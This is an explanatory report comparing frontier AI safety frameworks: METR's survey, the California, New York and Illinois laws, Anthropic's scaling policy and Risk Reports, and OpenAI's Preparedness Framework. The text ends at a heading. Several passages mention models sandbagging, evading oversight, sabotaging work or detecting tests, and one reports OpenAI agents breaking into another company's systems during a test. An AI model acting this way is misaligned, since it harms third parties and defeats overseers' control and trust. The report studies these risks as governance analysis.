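# Frontier AI safety plans compared: what developers and outside groups propose, and what they assume about alignment, evaluation and pauses

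## What a frontier safety plan is and where these plans came from

A frontier AI safety plan is a document in which a company, research group or public body sets out how to keep the most capable AI models from causing severe harm. "Frontier" means the leading edge of general ability, where a few companies train models at great expense. The harms include a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack on a power grid, or escaping its developer's control. The first plan from an AI company dates from September 2023. By the summer of 2026, three American states had passed laws requiring large developers to write one.

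The most common kind of plan is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. A framework is an operating document, so an employee should be able to learn from it which tests come before a release, what result would be alarming, and who decides how to respond.

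Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend. A model is misaligned when it pursues something else, such as pleasing the people who grade its work and hiding its mistakes from them. Many frameworks set this problem aside, but research strategies for alignment address it. In these strategies, scientists explain which methods they expect to produce aligned models and what would have to be true for those methods to work. Some scientists count on automated alignment research, the use of AI systems to do the research that makes later AI systems safe. The same skills could also contribute to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human work.

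Policy proposals about the pace of development are written for governments, or for developers acting together, and concern how fast anyone should build more capable models, if at all. They range from an international halt to arrangements under which a leading developer uses a months-long lead for safety work.

These documents are published separately but depend on one another. In a framework, a developer commits to safeguards that researchers must be able to supply. If the researchers can't supply them, the developer has to wait, and whether waiting is practical depends on what its rivals do.

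### The if-then structure

Most frameworks rest on a promise that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer will have certain protections in place before going further. Suppose, for example, that a developer fears its next model could help someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology make and release a known pathogen. The release is the harm, and specialists call the route from the model to that harm the threat model.

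The developer now sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a model requires stated safeguards. Here the threshold might be giving such a person much more help than textbooks and a search engine would. The developer should set it before it has a finished model and a launch date, because after that it has strong reasons to find the results harmless.

The developer then tests the model. In an uplift trial, one group of novices plans the laboratory work with the model's help, another group plans it without, and experts mark both sets of plans. Anthropic ran such trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates models for dangerous abilities. If the helped group does far better, the model is at or near the line. If it does not, the developer still has to ask whether it tried hard enough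 to draw out the most the model can do, an effort called elicitation. A model that refuses half the questions or has poor tools will look weaker than it would if a determined user were working with it. A model may also recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness and can change how it behaves.

Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer must apply safeguards, which are measures to keep a capable model from causing harm. For the pathogen, these could include training the model to decline such requests, using a second model to screen conversations, and offering the strongest version only to vetted customers. Safeguards also include security, above all for the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, because a thief who copied them could strip out the other protections. Developers combine several safeguards so that one failure does not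 by itself lead to harm, an approach called defence in depth.

Next, somebody decides whether to release the model, release it with limits, hold it back, or stop training. A plan's pause clause specifies when training or release must stop. A plan may also contain a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax its requirements, or not pause, if rivals lack similar safeguards. Besides public launch, the decision also covers internal deployment, which is a developer's own use of a model, often before the public can use it. A model that writes most of a company's code can do damage there even if it has no outside customers.

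Some developers ask for a safety case at this point, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. This shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which must make this argument before it may proceed, so weak tests leave its case incomplete. If a plan has only a threshold, weak tests work in the developer's favour, because it has to add safeguards only when the tests show danger.

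Last, the developer discloses what it found and did, usually in a report that accompanies the model. Readers depend on what the developer chose to include. Embedded evaluators can check more because they are outside assessors who work inside a developer, with access to its internal models and records.

The if-then form is attractive because people who disagree about whether dangerous models are one year away or twenty can still agree on what to do when one arrives. But it only works if the tests detect the dangerous ability before it does harm, and if the safeguards the plan calls for exist by then.

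### From one company's policy to twelve

METR introduced the concept in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), the earlier edition of the comparison, records that Anthropic adopted the first policy in September 2023, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed before governments took up the idea. Governments did so at the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, vowed to publish frameworks on how they would measure the risks of their models. Signatories from outside the United States included Mistral AI from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China.

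Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index, listed twelve that had published a policy by December 2025. Six had published none, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The remaining two had published other kinds of documents. IBM's summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung's was a framework for AI that runs on its devices. So a year and a half after Seoul, two in five signatories had not published the kind of policy the commitments called for, which they were not obliged to do because the commitments were voluntary.

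METR's staff read the twelve policies for nine shared elements and counted how many policies contained each.

| Element | Policies that contain it, out of twelve |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Oversight, internal or external | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
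| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation of capabilities in testing | 7 |

All twelve companies promise some safeguards and some oversight, the elements that burden a developer least. Fewer commit to elements that could force them to give up a product. Four state no condition under which they would stop developing a model, and five don't commit to testing for the most a model can do, without which a threshold means little. Six policies have all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42.

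METR's count records whether each policy contains an element, not how strong that element is, and METR's staff note that the policies differ substantially. Cohere and NVIDIA, for instance, focus more on risks in particular fields of use than on catastrophe. The count is also becoming outdated, since METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and its *Published company policies* lists five later versions, beginning with version 3.0 in February 2026.

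METR found that the three most common threat models in the frameworks were help with biological weapons, cyberattack, and automated AI research and development, in which models speed up the making of further models. Only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI name misalignment or loss of control as a separate risk area. On the whole, the frameworks of late 2025 were plans for dealing with people who misuse a model, or with AI progress too fast for people to supervise. Plans for dealing with a model that is itself the adversary appeared mostly in the research strategies.

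### What the law requires of a framework

California was the first American state to act. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which became law on 29 September 2025, says that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The act covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, though its main duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenues above 500 million dollars in the previous year. It addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime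 without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

A large developer must publish a framework describing its approach to ten topics. Four closely follow the if-then steps: thresholds, safeguards, a review of both before the developer deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house, and the use of third parties to assess the risks. Five others cover the security of unreleased weights, incident response, internal governance, outside standards and revisions to the framework. The tenth is the risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the mechanisms meant to oversee it. The list therefore covers loss of control more fully than most of the voluntary policies did.

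California requires a developer to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, the commitments in a framework are therefore legally binding, and a breach can cost up to one million dollars per violation. But the ten topics do not include a pause clause, and the legislature let developers set their own thresholds. A developer may also change its framework at any time, provided that it publishes the new text and a justification within thirty days. The law thus holds a developer only to its current commitments, and the risk of a fine gives it some reason to promise less.

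The European Union went into more detail about what a plan must contain. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, and the chapter on safety and security applies to providers of the most advanced models. Signing is optional, but the Act's duties apply either way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter. Meta declined, so it must show by other adequate means that it complies, Kodama and Chen explain. Signatories commit to create, implement and update a "state-of-the-art" framework, according to the text reproduced on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. They must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

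The Code of Practice contains a legal counterpart to the pause clause. Under Measure 4.2, signatories decide whether to go ahead with development, release or use based on whether they judge the risks acceptable. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) sets this measure beside the companies' own rules. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators to examine each new model unless it counts as about as safe as an earlier one, or safer, and recommends giving them at least twenty business days of access before release. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, and its powers include recalling a model.

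New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment brought the act close to California's law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that legislators replaced the original "safety and security protocol" with a "frontier AI framework", the term California uses. The framework must cover the same ten topics as California's, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles them. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with fifteen days in California, and a repeated violation can cost three million dollars. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services administers the act and may add reporting requirements by regulation.

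Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, it requires large developers to publish a framework on the familiar ten topics and to hire an independent auditor each year. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, singles out the annual audit as what California and New York lack. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the outcome. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it deviated and how good its internal controls are. Within thirty days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor examines only compliance, so a developer that follows a weak framework could pass.

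These state laws may not all survive. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), President Trump has directed federal agencies by executive order to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The firm considers New York's and California's laws prime candidates for challenge.

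### Four questions for any plan

Company policies, research agendas and treaty proposals differ in format, but they all have to take a position, stated or implied, on the same few issues.

- How fast does the plan expect capability to come? Annual reviews suit slow progress and fail if a model gains a dangerous skill between two of them.
- What does it think people can measure? A threshold presupposes a test that can find the ability, and a pause clause presupposes that the test does so early enough.
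- How does it expect models to be aligned? Some plans name methods, some expect AI systems to find the methods, and some assume that safeguards will hold even if alignment fails.
- Who can stop? It may be a chief executive, a board, a regulator or a group of states, and each has something to lose by stopping.

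## Anthropic: from a promise to pause to roadmaps and risk reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023, and the company has revised it eight times since. The early versions defined AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which matched levels of dangerous ability with the safeguards each would need. Their central promise was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that general promise. Anthropic now commits to delay only in certain competitive situations, and relies more on public goals and published risk assessments.

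### How the rules changed before version 3

The 2023 policy required Anthropic to test its models every three months, devote 1% of compute to elicitation, and keep a safety margin wide enough for a sixfold increase in scale. A year later the company reviewed its compliance and found several lapses, which the policy's web page still lists (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting a model reason in writing or sampling several answers and keeping the best. In one area, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk.

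Version 2.0, of October 2024, removed or relaxed the numbers. It required a full assessment after six months of improvements to a model or a fourfold rise in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. Staff now had to make a case that a model was still far enough from each threshold, instead of running a fixed list of tests. Anthropic said that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance, and that a fixed list could miss new risks. Version 2.0 also added a threshold for AI research and development (AI R&D). A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own had previously required stronger safeguards, but now only led to more testing.

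Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. Version 2.1, in March, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. It also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Version 2.2, in May, removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic reasoned that the danger from weapons at this level came mostly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model.

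Anthropic kept the main promise throughout. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) begins by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. But Anthropic could always amend the policy, and it had warned in earlier versions that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones.

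On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### What Anthropic will do alone, and what it recommends to everyone

Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite was based on more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. Four updates followed in less than five months. The fourth, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has been in force since 8 July. The main structural change is that Anthropic now separates the safeguards it expects to deliver regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry needs. It sets out both for four capability thresholds.

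| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon: a model significantly helps people with basic technical training | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons: a model can stand in for scarce experts | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with much stronger security |
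| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings: a model could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Publish its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the level of risk | Make a strong argument that the models will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automated R&D: a model can replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers | Pursue unconventional security research, keep full records of AI development, assess alignment and publish the results for outside review | Make a strong argument that covers states, the company's own staff and the models themselves |

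Anthropic repeatedly asks for a "strong argument", by which it seems to mean something close to a safety case. It says it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough once it has. It also says its old lists of required controls were too rigid, so it now describes what a developer should be able to show. It concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as good evidence, and suggests that third parties should decide which arguments are adequate.

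Anthropic's own plan falls further short of its recommendations at some thresholds than at others. For known weapons, it expects to continuously meet the standard it recommends for the industry, but does not guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. For automated R&D, it expects only to lead the industry in reducing risk. The very demanding standard it recommends there would require a developer to show that even its chief executive could not misuse the models to cause a catastrophe, and would require its analysts to consider whether the models had tampered with the evidence.

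A developer crosses the automated R&D threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automation. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, which increases effective scale ninefold. Doubling the speed would fit two such years of progress into one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because progress does not always grow in proportion to input.

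The faster pace must also be twice the best that developers sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that the threshold is not crossed if progress would have slowed by half without AI tools and the tools only restore it to its old speed. AI would be contributing a great deal in that case, but the forces slowing progress might continue to offset its help. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and admits that this has been hard to define.

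### The old and new pause clauses

Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the automated R&D threshold. In the new policy, the commitments to delay apply only to such models, and they depend on what competitors are doing.

| Situation | Versions 1.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause until adequate safeguards are in place | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
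| All competitors with such models, or close to having them, have strong safeguards | Pause until adequate safeguards are in place | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | Pause until adequate safeguards are in place, unless Anthropic amends the policy | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic made the change with the last of these situations in mind. It describes a collective action problem, in which no developer can secure a safe outcome by acting alone. If a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not arisen yet but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

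The remaining commitments are narrower than the table may suggest. A model that crosses either weapons threshold does not trigger a delay unless it is also highly capable. Anthropic itself decides which situation it is in, and expects that it will often lack the information to be sure. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor that adopts a clearly better safeguard at similar cost, but does not promise to delay until it has done so. In version 3.1, after questions from readers, Anthropic clarified that it may pause in other circumstances too, and said it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

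Critics reply that a company that can decide case by case has committed itself to little. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and sees little in it that would bind Anthropic. He gives most weight to the regular reports, the published goals and the need for several people to approve large advances. In October 2026, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the new version among reasons to doubt the company. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he objected that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk.

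Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin with a list of costly decisions, including supporting California's SB 53, filtering biology questions very aggressively and delaying the release of the Mythos model. These decisions are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but they do not answer Calvin's objection, which was about what the company is required to do when its leaders would prefer to continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) himself writes that keeping control of AI depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back.

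The law may not make up for the missing promise. Anthropic describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Calvin also complained that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than the policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

### Risk Reports and who approves them

Since version 3.0, Anthropic has had to explain its decisions in a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated R&D than the models it has already analysed. These internal models include, at a minimum, any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis of it.

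A system card, the document that accompanies a new model, mostly concerns that one release. In a Risk Report, Anthropic assesses how much danger remains after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. One report has about four pages on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the argument that misaligned models will not cause a catastrophe into eight claims. It argues, for example, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour would probably have been detected, and that monitoring would probably stop much of the harm from less pervasive misalignment. It also lists weak points in the argument: models may be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes, may recognize tests more often, or may change suddenly as they grow.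 The report includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may be useful criticism but is hardly independent.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report and make the final decision on development and deployment. The officer also proposes amendments, interprets unclear passages, reviews major contracts and receives reports of possible violations. Staff can take complaints about the officer to a board member.

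After approving a report, the two executives send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The board and the Trust must also approve the report if the decision to proceed depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies already create. If Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and partly relies on that argument, it must also use the report to compare its safeguards with those of competitors and describe what it has done to alert the public and press for regulation.

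Outsiders have a smaller role. Anthropic must obtain an external review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. The Trust can also request a review, and since April 2026 it has approved the choice of reviewers. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete version of the report and have 30 days to comment publicly on its reasoning, conclusions and redactions. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. The company calls the arrangement an experiment because no established profession does this work.

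Anthropic also gives the full report to at least 200 employees, so people with inside knowledge can object if the public version misleads. Until July 2026, all staff with ordinary clearance received it. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

### One roadmap goal from start to finish

Anthropic maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. It describes these as goals it will publicly grade itself on, rather than hard commitments. It may change the goals, but says it will try not to lower one just because it has failed to reach it. It hopes that public deadlines will make departments cooperate on work that competes with commercial priorities.

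One goal concerned red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic uses AI systems called classifiers to screen conversations, and it pays bounties to outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past the classifiers. Hundreds of people had taken part, but the company feared that a government with a large team would do better. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company set out in February 2026 to build an internal method by 1 January 2027 that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty participants combined. It was moderately confident of success, since the outcome of the research was uncertain.

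Anthropic also chose the test in advance. Staff would write a report on whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounty programme. They built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with bounties that ran between 20 April and 11 September 2026. The system and the human participants attacked three generations of the classifiers that guard against biological weapons, using the same eight questions. Anthropic compared the system's result with the best human submission for each question and classifier generation. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied one. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October and removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October.

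The test was demanding because it compared the system with the best human entry each time, and the system won by a large margin. But Anthropic designed, ran and judged the contest itself, and had not yet published its planned detailed account when it declared success. The original goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, but the reported comparison involved only biological ones. Anthropic built the system to match a state's experts, and beating bounty hunters does not establish that it can. Still, finding weaknesses faster gives Anthropic more chances to repair them before an attacker uses them.

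Other goals had less clear outcomes. Anthropic postponed part of a project on extreme security from May to September so staff could work on more ordinary improvements. It then reported that it had broadly achieved the goal, although it had not focused on the physical security controls in the original description. It also finished a study of how long to keep customers' data, then decided that a further public goal would not help.

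Anthropic's alignment goal, due on 1 October 2026, had two parts. Anthropic planned to check that its training data agreed with Claude's Constitution, a public document on the character and principles it wants its models to have, and to test its alignment assessments thoroughly on models that staff had deliberately made misaligned. It retired the goal on 19 October. The data check had found nothing that existing reviews missed, so Anthropic no longer runs it routinely, and the tests on misaligned models had been less extensive than intended. The Roadmap as of that date (Anthropic, 2026) lists five dated goals, two on policy and the others on security, investigating attacks and monitoring internal AI development. None is for alignment, and Anthropic says it is considering which goals would be most effective.

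### Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

In September 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 5.5 had reached either of its two chemical and biological weapons thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. It concluded in the model's system card that Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

CB-1 is the threshold for known types of weapon. Anthropic's plan calls for the ASL-3 protections when a model reaches CB-1. These include the classifiers, controls on who can be exempted from them, continual searches for jailbreaks, and security against theft.

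CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs from leading universities. Without the model, this team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model reaches CB-2 if the team could use it instead of the specialist and still complete the whole project, from designing the agent to spreading it. Anthropic compares this with a world that has only the AI models of 2023, so help from other recent models does not make a new one look harmless. If Opus 5.5 had reached CB-2, Anthropic would have had to extend its protections to more uses of the model and work with policymakers on ways to detect and respond to the most likely attacks.

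The wording of CB-2 matters because a model can help experts a great deal without replacing one. Anthropic revised the threshold in May 2026, saying the new version better matched the danger it had in mind. The Roadmap still describes it differently. There, a model need only "significantly help" a capable team, but the weapon must be far more destructive than COVID-19. The current wording covers less destructive weapons but requires the model to contribute more. A model found to be below CB-2 could therefore still help a well-funded group substantially.

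Anthropic's decision on automated R&D was less clear-cut. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended prospectus of 10 November 2026, in which the company told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen current models do. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think that model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible because Anthropic can meet the threshold by expecting progress to double. An earlier outside assessment, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

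The policy requires an external review once a sufficiently redacted Risk Report covers a highly capable model, and Anthropic had not said that Mythos 5.2 was one. But its commitment to delay when it is ahead also applies if it will "imminently develop" such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic was also considering revising the policy again to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

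### Anthropic's position on the four questions

Anthropic requires extra analyses of risky models between its regular reports because it expects AI capabilities to advance quickly. In its Roadmap, the company calls it plausible that its systems could, as soon as early 2027, automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

Anthropic doubts that anyone can say in advance which tests will be decisive. It relies on experts to weigh all the evidence about a model, and on reviewers and employees to challenge the experts' conclusions. It also warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

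Anthropic trains its models to follow Claude's Constitution in order to align them. It then looks for misalignment by observing their behaviour and studying their internals, and monitors them in use to catch anything those checks missed. It considers the current risk of catastrophic sabotage very low but not negligible. According to UA.News, Anthropic does not currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build its successors safely without meaningful human oversight.

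The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the power to stop. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also agree before Anthropic continues on the grounds that its competitors are no safer. Anthropic would prefer third parties to judge the safety arguments of every frontier developer. It has given itself until 15 January 2027 to propose how governments could influence the pace of AI development, or to explain why it will not.

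## OpenAI: capability levels, and safety cases for training

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and the current version dates from 15 April 2025. If a model reaches the most dangerous level of ability, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic gave up a similar rule in February 2026. A model first reached that level in September 2026. By then, OpenAI had announced that it would rewrite the framework, partly because its agents had broken into another company's systems during a test.

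### Which dangers the framework covers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns severe harm, which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This is a far higher bar than the fifty casualties or one billion dollars in California's law. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal route from the capability to severe harm.
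- **Measurable.** It can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe.** At least one plausible threat model ends in harm on the scale defined above.
- **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI judges that three capabilities qualify as Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It puts five others in Research Categories, for which it promises to develop threat models and better tests. One is nuclear and radiological capability, which OpenAI says it can't fully study because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. The other four are a model's ability to act for long periods without human direction, underperform on purpose in tests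 (sandbagging), survive and acquire resources on its own, and undermine its safeguards. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its categories and now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

Under the second criterion, a danger that nobody can yet measure well gets less demanding treatment, and most dangers from misaligned models are of this sort. OpenAI partly makes up for this by linking the two lists. For example, if a model can act alone for long periods and is also dangerous in a tracked category, OpenAI calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment. If a model sandbags, staff should find a way around the sandbagging or assume the model is as capable as it plausibly could be.

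### High and Critical capability

Each tracked category has two capability thresholds: High, for models that significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical, for models that create a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help to make known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
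| Cybersecurity | Automates entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

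OpenAI requires strong security while it develops a High model, and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment. In cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. In self-improvement, however, the only specific requirement at this level is security.

For a Critical model, the safeguards must be sufficient during development too, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In all three categories, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI can then resume development, but the work must meet that standard. The framework does not define the standard. Its appendix lists many possible safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones, because OpenAI expected to update the document before any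 model reached that level.

OpenAI sets its self-improvement threshold at a fivefold pace of progress, while Anthropic's requires only a doubling of the earlier pace. OpenAI's example of a fivefold pace is a generation of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, that takes four weeks. Judged by speed alone, a company could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold and still be far from OpenAI's Critical level, where the duty to halt begins.

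### From test results to a decision

Before each deployment the framework covers, staff run automated tests and compare the results with scores OpenAI chose beforehand as signs that a model may have reached a threshold. To approximate what a determined attacker could achieve, they test a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best tools available. They put their findings in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different departments. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or whether more evidence is needed, for instance from laboratory studies or expert testers.

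Staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that it works and the risk that remains. OpenAI treats malicious users and misaligned models separately. To show that malicious users are not a serious danger, staff can argue that such users cannot extract the dangerous ability, that monitoring will stop them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For misalignment, they can argue that the model cannot act alone, has sound values, follows instructions reliably, works under effective oversight or lacks the permissions to do damage. The report is close to a safety case, but it covers a planned deployment, not the training before it.

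The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair and may make decisions without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse one or order a different course. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations. Outside evaluators take part only if suitable ones are available and OpenAI decides that a model warrants it.

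OpenAI's competitor clause lets it lower its own requirements in an area if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are more protective.

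These conditions are stricter than anything in Anthropic's policy for the same situation, where Anthropic does not commit to delay. But they constrain OpenAI less if a rival has already released a dangerous system without safeguards, because a second such system adds less to the overall risk and OpenAI can remain "more protective" with modest safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group also considers rivals' deployments when it judges ordinary Safeguards Reports, so competitors can affect the outcome even if OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause.

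### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

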